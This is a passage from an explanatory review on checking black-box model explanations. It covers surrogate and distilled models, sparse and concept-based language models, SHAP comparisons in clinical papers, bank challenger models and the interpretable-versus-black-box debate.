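Both columns measure error against the true values. An additive model could have reached an error of 0.02, so the copies must have learned the networks' mistakes. The copy of the large network was slightly more accurate than the original, probably because it could not reproduce the network's spurious interactions. A copy can therefore make a black box look slightly more accurate than it is.

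In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues ran a similar check on data from pneumonia patients. They trained a network on measurements that doctors had grouped into ranges, then gave the copy only the raw measurements. The copy's curves showed steps at the edges of the ranges, which it could have learned only from the network. On five real datasets, the copies also reproduced the network at least as well as curves made by averaging SHAP values. For loan scores, the copy's error was 1.74 and the SHAP curves' error was 4.83, but for the FICO credit data the errors were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.16.

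Interactions between inputs remained a problem for the additive copy. On hourly bike rentals, the network's error was 0.38 and the additive copy's was 0.98. Adding pair terms reduced the copy's error to 0.60. The copy also spread effects across correlated inputs. After Tan and colleagues doubled the rentals at certain temperatures, a bump appeared in the curve for "feels like" temperature as well as the one for temperature.

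The later paper includes a study of whether people can use such copies. Fifty people with some training in machine learning or a related science each saw one explanation of the bike-rental network. Among the 24 who saw either five additive curves or a decision tree of similar accuracy, the results were:

| Task | Additive curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two inputs correctly | 75% | 58% |
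| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

With about a dozen people per group, the gap in the first row amounts to two people. Simpler explanations worked better for simple tasks. Everyone with a two-input tree could calculate how a change in temperature would alter the prediction, but only 14% of those with two additive curves could. The study took the correct ranking of inputs from the explanations, so it tested whether people read the copies correctly, not whether the copies were faithful to the network.

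### Audits from 2026

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults in real models and checked whether an auditor, GPT-6 Astra, found them. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 altered versions, each with one fault: a predicted risk that was too low for a group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could query it but not see inside it.

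The language model wrote copies that explained 97.6% of the variance in the black-box models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for an additive copy fitted by an analyst. Its copies were hardly transparent, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and all three failures involved the smallest reversal. However, the prompt named the three kinds of problem, and a purpose-written script found all 24 faults.

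Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the other problems that GPT-6 Astra reported, and 60% of these failed their test of the model's average behaviour. Most of the reports that failed described real but small steps in tree-based models, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs, so a copy can be faithful to a model and still mostly reproduce noise in that model's training data.

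A copy can fit the black box well overall and still miss a serious fault. Suppose the black box's predicted log-odds have a variance of 1.5 across patients and are 1.0 too low for a tenth of them. A copy that missed this error but was otherwise perfect would leave a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 unexplained, so it would still explain 94% of the variance.

Auditors who can query a black box can choose which cases to test it on. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients and asked three older language models to estimate their kidney function from age, sex, race and a blood test. They then fitted a copy to each model's estimates, using the same form as the standard clinical formula. A 2009 version of that formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, a correction that doctors have since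 rejected. The copies' multipliers for Black patients were 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This is stronger evidence about race than the COMPAS audit provides. Han and colleagues drew each patient's characteristics at random and wrote every prompt themselves, so no unrecorded fact about the patients could have influenced the estimates. They also compared the copies with a published formula instead of an outcome model, so errors in an outcome model could not affect the comparison.

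Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, followed Distill-and-Compare more closely. They fitted the same kind of logistic regression to a German bank's past credit ratings and to the ratings that five language models gave the same applicants, then compared the weights by cosine similarity, where 1 means the weights are in identical proportions. The similarities ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%. This difference does not show up in their accuracies of 52.5% and 48.3%, although both are close to chance.

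### Same outputs, different reasons

A mimic is trained to match the black box's outputs on the cases in the table, but several sets of reasons can produce those outputs. In the duplicated-salary example, the copy might use the payroll figure while the black box uses the one on the application form, and an auditor who cannot query the black box could not detect the difference.

Dembinsky and colleagues therefore list a separate test for copies, called internal faithfulness. The auditor runs the same post-hoc method on the black box and the copy and measures how many of their top-ranked inputs match. Another version compares the smallest input changes that would reverse each model's decision. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that equally accurate copies of a computer simulation can have completely different attributions. It uses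 NDCG to compare the attributions. This measure, borrowed from search engines, gives most weight to the top of a list and equals 1 for a perfect match.

High NDCG values can be misleading. In the earlier loan case, where late payments and debt ratio swapped places at the top, the usual version of NDCG is 0.91 with the black box as the reference and 0.95 with the additive model as the reference. A list that completely reversed the black box's order would still score 0.58.

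Language models from different developers also agree more on outputs than on reasons, although none is a trained copy of another. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts. For a typical pair, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variance in the other's, but the effects of deleting a sentence on one model's log-odds explained only 45% of the variance in the effects on the other's. Part of the gap came from pooling questions whose true answer was yes with those whose true answer was no, since two models that both answer correctly will have similar outputs. Among questions whose true answer was no, the figures were 41% for log-odds and 43% for deletion effects.

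Comparing a copy's SHAP values with the black box's runs into the original problem, that nobody knows whether SHAP describes the black box correctly. But an auditor who can query the black box can measure how closely the copy matches it. If the copy's error is small both on real applicants and on the mixed cases that SHAP constructs, the copy's curves must be close to the black box's exact interventional SHAP values. A large mismatch between those curves and the SHAP values computed for the black box would then point to a mistake in the SHAP calculation, which a comparison with an outcome model could not establish.

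## Language models and interpretable networks trained beside them

A loan model and its additive copy share a list of named inputs, so an auditor can compare them input by input. Two language models have only text as a common input, and they may divide it into different tokens, the words and word fragments they read. The seventh token of one prompt has no fixed relation to the seventh token of the next, so an auditor can't draw a curve for "input 7". Chlenski and colleagues avoided these problems by deleting whole sentences, which works on any pair of language models.

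Comparing what happens inside the models is harder. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through alternating layers. Attention layers copy information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Position 460 in one network's list need not correspond to position 460 in another's. An engineer could renumber a layer's neurons, move their connections to match, and get the same outputs. Comparing two networks therefore requires building a common unit first, and researchers have tried two: a trained translation between the networks' activations (the values these numbers take on a given text), and a fixed vocabulary of concepts.

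### Networks with most weights set to zero

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

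They then looked for the circuit, or part of each model, that performed each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A pruning program searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% on the right answer) while holding every other component at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models with the same overall loss.

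The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it. One channel becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. An analyst who wanted to cross-check a leading commercial model would have no equally accurate sparse model to compare it with. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted one by one, which is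 not true of dense models.

### A prediction that carried over to dense models

One task was to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The sparse model's circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes with two brackets if the average is high. To take invented numbers, one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly close a nested list of that length with one bracket. The full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

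This is evidence about the dense models, because reading the sparse circuit led to a prediction that could have proved false for them. It is weaker evidence that the dense models also average, since long lists would cause errors in many other methods of counting brackets. Gao and colleagues also report that sparse and dense models make their largest errors on much the same tokens. The correlation is about as strong as that between dense models trained with different random seeds, but it covers only outputs, which can match even when the models produce them in different ways.

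### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

To look inside a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a new sparse model together with a set of bridges to the dense one. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. Training has three goals:

1. The sparse model should predict text well on its own.
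2. Each bridge should convert one model's activations into the other's with little error.
3. Hybrid runs should give the same output as the dense model. In a hybrid run, a text passes through one model up to some layer, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other model.

The researchers then change a single channel in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. For the quotation-mark task, the change in the dense model's activations is

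$$\Delta h = s\,(a_{\text{single}} - a_{\text{double}})\,g$$

Here $a_{\text{single}}$ and $a_{\text{double}}$ are the channel's activations on the two versions of the prompt, g is the decoder's list of weights for that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. If the channel is −3 for a single mark and +3 for a double one, $a_{\text{single}} - a_{\text{double}}$ is −6. With s = 1, a dense channel with a decoder weight of 0.2 falls by 1.2.

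Gao and colleagues tried this on two features of a four-layer dense model. In the first test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they shifted the quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second test used a channel that marks lines that start with words such as "while" or "if" and end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", and they shifted the channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

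### What swapping activations adds

Suppose a dense network stores the type of quotation mark in two places but reads only one of them when it closes the string. The sparse model's quote-type channel would correlate perfectly with both, but only changing the copy the network reads would change the answer. The correlation shows that the information is present, and an intervention can show that the network uses it. Similarly, the cross-check on loan models can succeed without showing what the black box uses.

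The bridge tests still have limits. The sparse model is closer to a mimic model than to an independently trained one, since its training rewards it for matching the dense model at every layer. That training already requires the dense model to give the right answer when it receives the sparse model's converted activations, for both single and double marks. The test adds the finding that one readable channel carries much of the difference. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that changing activations along a chosen direction can work by switching on a normally inactive route through the network.

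If the effect is real, the first test shows that the dense model's last attention layer reads the type of quotation mark and that this information affects its answer. The test does not show how the dense model computes the type, or that it has anything like the sparse model's separate channel for finding the opening mark.

*Verdict Tier 4*, part of a framework for grading claims about neural networks, counts agreement between methods only if they would not fail for the same reasons. The bracket prediction and the bridge tests meet this condition because the prediction doesn't depend on a bridge. But they concern different tasks, so they don't support each other's conclusions about any one mechanism. Predicting a new failure in string closing and then testing it on the dense model would provide both kinds of evidence about the same circuit.

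### Whether the readable circuit is the real one

A sparse circuit may not even describe the sparse model correctly. The pruning program searches for a small set of parts that can do the task, but with everything else frozen, those parts might do it differently than they do in the full model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the sparse models actually compute.

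Gao and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance, which shows that the model needs those parts. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Under this test, replacing an irrelevant component's activation with any value it takes on other texts, not only the average, should not hurt performance.

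Other readable replacements have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a popular tool that replaces a network's MLP layers. In a toy network whose workings were known, the tool could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step links. By analogy, if a network first finds a city's country and then the country's currency, the tool might match the network's outputs while wrongly showing a direct link from city to currency.

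Starting from the dense model should reduce the risk. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained existing models with a penalty on every attention link, holding the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

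No bridge is needed here, because each attention head keeps its place and a researcher can compare it before and after retraining. But a nearly unchanged loss shows only that the retrained model predicts text about as well as before. Retraining could still have changed how it does so, and then the simpler circuits would not describe the original model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead looks for circuits by breaking a network's own weights into simpler pieces.

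### A language model with a fixed list of concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) choose the units of explanation before training. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has a library of 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". To build the library, they had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and trained a second model to label the whole training text.

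Just before the output, Steerling-8B splits its list of numbers for each token, h, into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of the named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum of unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible word is linear in h, so anyone can read off each concept's contribution, as with an additive model.

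Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes:

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in a word's score, $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the tolerance. If the publishing concept contributes 1.5 to the score of "journal", removing it should lower that score by about 1.5. The second condition, validity, requires training to have covered the altered state. SHAP often breaks this condition by running a model on unrealistic applicants. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so its inputs had missing words throughout training.

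The model's method for attributing its outputs to input words is less certain to be valid. It uses integrated gradients along a path from the mask to the actual word, and the points in between are numerical blends of the two, which ordinary training on masked text does not include.

The exact sum over concepts is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. Because ε is whatever the concepts leave over, the three parts add up to h for any concepts, even random ones. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would make the sum "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and they report that concepts accounted for 87.6% of the prediction before instruction tuning. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, and it adds the absolute values of the contributions. If the named concepts contribute +5 to a score, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 10/11,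 or 91%, even though their contributions cancel and the score equals the remainder.

In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept. The library's names scored 3.98 on a five-point scale, and names written by other people scored 3.50. This is evidence that the library's names fit the text, but it doesn't establish what the variables represent inside the model. Madsen and colleagues point out that a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender.

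The readable sum covers only the last step, and an ordinary transformer decides which concepts are active. This gap showed in an early steering test, when Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the earlier layers and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they were pushed. They attribute this to the lack of such interventions in training, which means the test did not meet their own condition for validity. They then trained the model to respond, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The improvement shows that the model can learn to respond to the intervention, but not that the concept already played that role in the earlier layers.

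### Performance against ordinary models

The table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and the older open models that Madsen and colleagues compare it with:

| Model | Before instruction tuning (7 benchmarks) | After (6 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
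| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is 11% below the average of the other models before instruction tuning and 26% below it afterwards. The others were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. In a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without the concept layer. They found that the layer lowered performance slightly and that this effect did not grow with scale. A cross-check needs models of similar accuracy, so LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B would be the most suitable partners in the table.

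### Comparing one training run with another

Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed library also makes training runs comparable. Two runs will end with different weights, but their explanations will use the same concepts and the same meaning of "absent". This gives the explanations a common unit, at least for the named concepts, but does not make them agree. Models of loan data, for example, have always shared a fixed list of inputs, and equally accurate ones still give different attributions.

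No 2026 study appears to compare the built-in attributions of a model like Steerling-8B with post-hoc attributions of an ordinary language model. The smaller models from the scaling experiments would suit such a study because some of those without a concept layer also learned by filling in masked words, which makes a missing word a valid input for both models in a pair. A researcher could mask each word of a prompt in turn and record how much each model's output changes. Comparing the two sets of changes would show whether the models rely on the same words. Comparing the ordinary model's post-hoc attributions with the changes in its output would test whether those attributions predict its behaviour.

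## Practitioner surveys and case reports from medicine and credit

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in tables with named inputs, so their analysts can cross-check explanations far more easily than people who study language models can. Surveys give some idea of how these analysts judge explanations, and many clinical papers now print a regression's coefficients beside a black box's SHAP values. No one knew the correct explanation of the black box in any of this work.

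### How analysts handle conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran two small studies of people who use explanation methods. In the first, they interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, recruited through the companies' explainable-machine-learning groups and mailing lists. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against it in the other, and the interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first explanation.

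The 84% comes from 25 specialists on teams that work on explanations. This is a small and unusual sample, and the figure may be quite different for data scientists in general. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, nevertheless attributes the figure to "a large practitioner study".

The second study was an online test, also with 25 participants, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Krishna and colleagues picked five pairs of explanations that disagreed strongly, all for a neural network trained on COMPAS data, and asked participants which explanation in each pair they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons, none of which depends on what the network computed, were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched intuition better (32%), and that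 LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

The often-quoted figure of 86% comes from a follow-up question about the participants' own work, in which 14 of them had met disagreements. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide, making 12 people, or 86%. The other two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Both studies looked at several explanation methods applied to one model, so they don't show how people react when a black box and a readable model disagree. The same paper's experiments are more relevant. On both COMPAS and German credit data, explanation methods disagreed about as much on a neural network as on a logistic regression, or more. This is another reason not to assume a method that does well on the readable model will do equally well on the black box.

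In a separate paper also titled *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Thirty-four had used post-hoc methods in a recent project, and 24 of those worked in academia. They could give more than one answer about how they had checked their explanations:

| How they checked | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
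| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 8.8% |

The answers do not include comparison with a second model, although nine of the 34 respondents had also used an interpretable model. Some of them may have counted a cross-check as a sanity check. Fifteen respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

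### The pneumonia case

The best-known case of a readable model changing people's minds about a black box comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that they ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77.

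The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, though it was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

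The researchers inferred that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", and chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the coefficient and change it. Caruana and colleagues point out that the researchers could have repaired the networks' handling of asthma as well. The researchers worried mainly about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

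This was not a full cross-check, because nobody had an explanation of the networks to compare with the rule. The researchers reasoned directly from one model to another. This required assuming that the networks had access to asthma or to inputs that reveal it, and that the pattern persisted after adjusting for the other inputs. If the asthmatic patients had been younger, for example, a network with age as an input might have given asthma no weight. The regression's coefficient is some evidence against this, because it measures the effect of asthma with the other inputs held fixed.

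They also assumed that an accurate model would have to learn the pattern, which is less certain. If 4% of patients have asthma, and 5% of them die compared with 11% of other patients, a network that ignored asthma would explain only 0.14 percentage points less of the variance in deaths. Its accuracy would hardly change, so high accuracy doesn't show that a network uses asthma.

The researchers could have tested the inference by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and checking whether the networks' estimates fell. But someone has to suspect a problem with asthma before running that test, and the readable rule gave the researchers a reason to. Even without the test, a moderate chance that the networks would send asthmatic patients home was a good reason not to use them.

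Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma pattern again and also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule system had missed. A cross-check of the two in the 1990s might therefore have found perfect agreement on asthma without revealing the other patterns.

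### Coefficients and SHAP values in clinical papers

Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026) made one of the more careful clinical comparisons in *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*. They trained several models with the same inputs on 432 thyroid surgery patients, 94 of whom had cancer, and tested them on 429 later patients. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.838, a random forest 0.843 and XGBoost 0.844, so the three were about equally accurate.

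They ranked the regression's inputs by standardised coefficient, which adjusts for how much each input varies, and the tree models' inputs by average SHAP value, ignoring signs. They also ran SHAP on the regression itself, which is the control step of a cross-check:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regression coefficients and SHAP on the same regression | 0.85 |
| Regression coefficients and SHAP on XGBoost | 0.77 |
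| Regression coefficients and SHAP on the random forest | 0.71 |
| SHAP on the regression and SHAP on XGBoost | 0.88 |
| SHAP on the regression and SHAP on the random forest | 0.69 |

The first row compares two rankings of the same model, so why isn't the correlation 1? One reason is that the two measures treat rare inputs differently. If a share p of patients have some feature, and its coefficient is β, then

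$$\text{standardised coefficient} = |\beta|\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{average SHAP value} = 2|\beta|\,p(1-p)$$

Solid nodules were present in 73% of the training patients. At that frequency, the average SHAP value is 0.89 times the standardised coefficient. For a family history of thyroid cancer, which 3.9% of them had, it is only 0.39 times the coefficient. SHAP therefore pushes rare features down the ranking even when both measures are exact. Using different patients for the two measures makes this worse. The SHAP values came from the test patients, only one of whom had raised levels of the hormone TSH, compared with seventeen of the training patients.

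When SHAP is applied to both models, the comparison uses the same measure for each. The regression's correlation with XGBoost then rises from 0.77 to 0.88, while its correlation with the random forest barely changes. The lower correlation with the random forest may partly reflect a difference in scale, because SHAP software often reports values in probabilities for random forests and in log-odds for regressions.

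Fernández Alba and colleagues conclude that the models ranked the inputs in broadly the same order, and that the data probably contained few nonlinear patterns for the tree models to exploit. They do not treat the agreement as proof that SHAP described the trees correctly. They also report small p-values for the correlations, such as 0.004 for the coefficients and the random forest, but these are evidence only that the two rankings are related, as they usually would be for two accurate models of the same patients.

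The correlation of 0.978 in *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive. It compares how SHAP ranked 13 inputs for XGBoost and for CatBoost, and swapping just four pairs of neighbours in one ranking would produce the same figure. Both are boosted-tree programs trained on the same 375 patients, so any error that SHAP makes on boosted trees could appear in both rankings. The researchers also fitted two kinds of logistic regression, whose accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the boosted trees, but they compared explanations only for the two boosting programs.

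Even tree models can differ in how they rank inputs. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.86 between XGBoost and LightGBM, but 0.67 between LightGBM and a random forest. All three models had the same top three inputs, but one lower input ranked ninth in XGBoost, tenth in LightGBM and twentieth in the random forest.

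In other clinical papers, the way the comparison was set up made agreement likely or changed what it meant. *Prevalence and clinical correlates of diabetes in hospitalized heart failure patients* used a logistic regression to choose the inputs, then trained XGBoost and a random forest on those inputs alone. The two SHAP rankings were "broadly consistent", but neither model could have relied on an input that the regression had rejected. Both models also predicted poorly on test patients, with AUCs of 0.622 and 0.656 compared with 0.840 and 0.872 in training, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of either model could mostly describe noise.

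*Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* reverses the usual direction by using a nonlinear model as an "independent cross-method check" on a logistic regression's ranking. The regression's formula already shows what it does, so the nonlinear model can only help to show whether the ranking is true of the data. Both models were trained on data from the same athletes, so the check is only partly independent.

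*Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* prints a regression's coefficients beside a tree model's SHAP values but warns that the two are not equivalent. A coefficient describes an association after adjusting for the other inputs, while SHAP values describe how a particular model reached its output. The paper also states the units of its SHAP values (log-odds), which many clinical papers omit.

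### Challenger models in banks

In banks, by contrast, a validation team may build a second model, often called a challenger, to check the one in use. The team runs the two side by side and investigates if the challenger predicts defaults better or if the models give many applicants very different scores.

The Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. They suggest that when testing the design of some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. They list these as separate options and do not ask banks to compare one model's reasons with another's. A separate part of the guidance covers comparing predictions with outcomes.

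The regulators state that the guidance, including these suggestions, sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and they exclude generative AI from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models in its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which includes a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

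Comparing only the outputs of two models can miss differences in the reasons behind them. Suppose a boosted-tree model and a challenger model both give an applicant a 30% chance of default, the first mainly because of late payments and the second mainly because of debt. A validation team that compared only the scores would find nothing to investigate.

The regulators also advise banks to consider the risks when several models rely on "common assumptions, data, or methodologies". A challenger trained on the bank's own loans has this problem, because the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the bank approved people with a past bankruptcy only if they had wealthy guarantors, and never recorded the guarantors. Both models could then learn that a past bankruptcy lowers the risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma does. Their explanations would agree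 and might both be faithful, but the bank would be wrong to lend to applicants with a past bankruptcy and no guarantor.

### Replacing the black box

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model instead of trying to explain a black box if the interpretable model is equally accurate. She reasons that an explanation that reproduced the black box perfectly would be a readable version of it, so nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation must be wrong about some cases. The last claim is too strong for SHAP, since a list of contributions can be a correct summary without reproducing the whole model, but her practical advice doesn't depend on that claim.

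Her argument creates a dilemma for cross-checking. The cross-check works best when the interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, but then a lender could usually switch to the interpretable model. If the interpretable model is clearly less accurate, faithful explanations of the two models will often differ, so disagreement reveals little. The cross-check is therefore most useful to people who cannot choose the model, such as an outside auditor or a bank that has to explain decisions it has already made.

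How often equal accuracy is possible is an empirical question. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, compared five kinds of additive or closely related models with six common machine-learning models on 12 tabular datasets. The table shows their largest gap in each type of task, along with results from the two medical studies:

| Task | Measure | Interpretable model | Best black box |
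|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC (higher is better) | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Hospital readmission | AUC (higher is better) | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Thyroid cancer | AUC (higher is better) | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Airline data | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| Bike rentals | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The pneumonia row compares the additive model only with newer black boxes. The neural networks of the 1990s outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

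Zschech and colleagues say the best black-box models scored very close to the interpretable ones, and conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but the additive model's error on bike rentals was 46% larger than XGBoost's, perhaps partly because they used default or recommended settings. Enouen and Liu's additive model with interaction terms did slightly better than a neural network on hourly bike rentals.

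The airline score comes from a model whose curves each combine many inputs, and Zschech and colleagues found such curves hard to interpret. Another of their additive models produced curves too jagged for them to make sense of. Additive models are not always readable, so an analyst should check readability as well as accuracy before replacing a black box with one.

If a gap remains after careful tuning, the analyst must decide whether the extra accuracy is worth having. Rudin argues that people who can read a model can improve it by finding errors in the data, which may close the gap. Accuracy on past records can also exaggerate the value of a black box. In the pneumonia case, deleting the asthma term would probably have made the model score slightly worse on past patients, because patients with asthma did die less often. It would also have made the model safer for deciding whom to send home.

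This reply does not work everywhere. In *A comparison and analysis of explainable clinical decision making*, a thesis on intensive-care patients, black boxes predicted outcomes better overall than interpretable models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models when they are feasible, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including language models. For these models, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

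### What published cases cannot show

Researchers may be less likely to publish a cross-check that finds a mismatch. Suppose 100 teams compare a regression with a black box, and 50 find a close match. If all 50 publish the comparison but only 10 of the others do, 83% of published comparisons will show a match, compared with 50% of all comparisons. A team that finds a mismatch might also drop the regression from the paper, or compare only the two models that agree. Readers can't tell how often this happens unless teams announce the comparison before they train the models.

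The correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 in the thyroid study are well above the average of 0.415 that Thackshanaramana found between tree models and logistic regression. Selective publication is one possible reason. Another is that the clinical papers average each input's importance over all patients before ranking, while Thackshanaramana compared the rankings for one case at a time. Averaging can hide large differences between the models' explanations of individual cases, which are the explanations that a doctor or a refused credit applicant receives.

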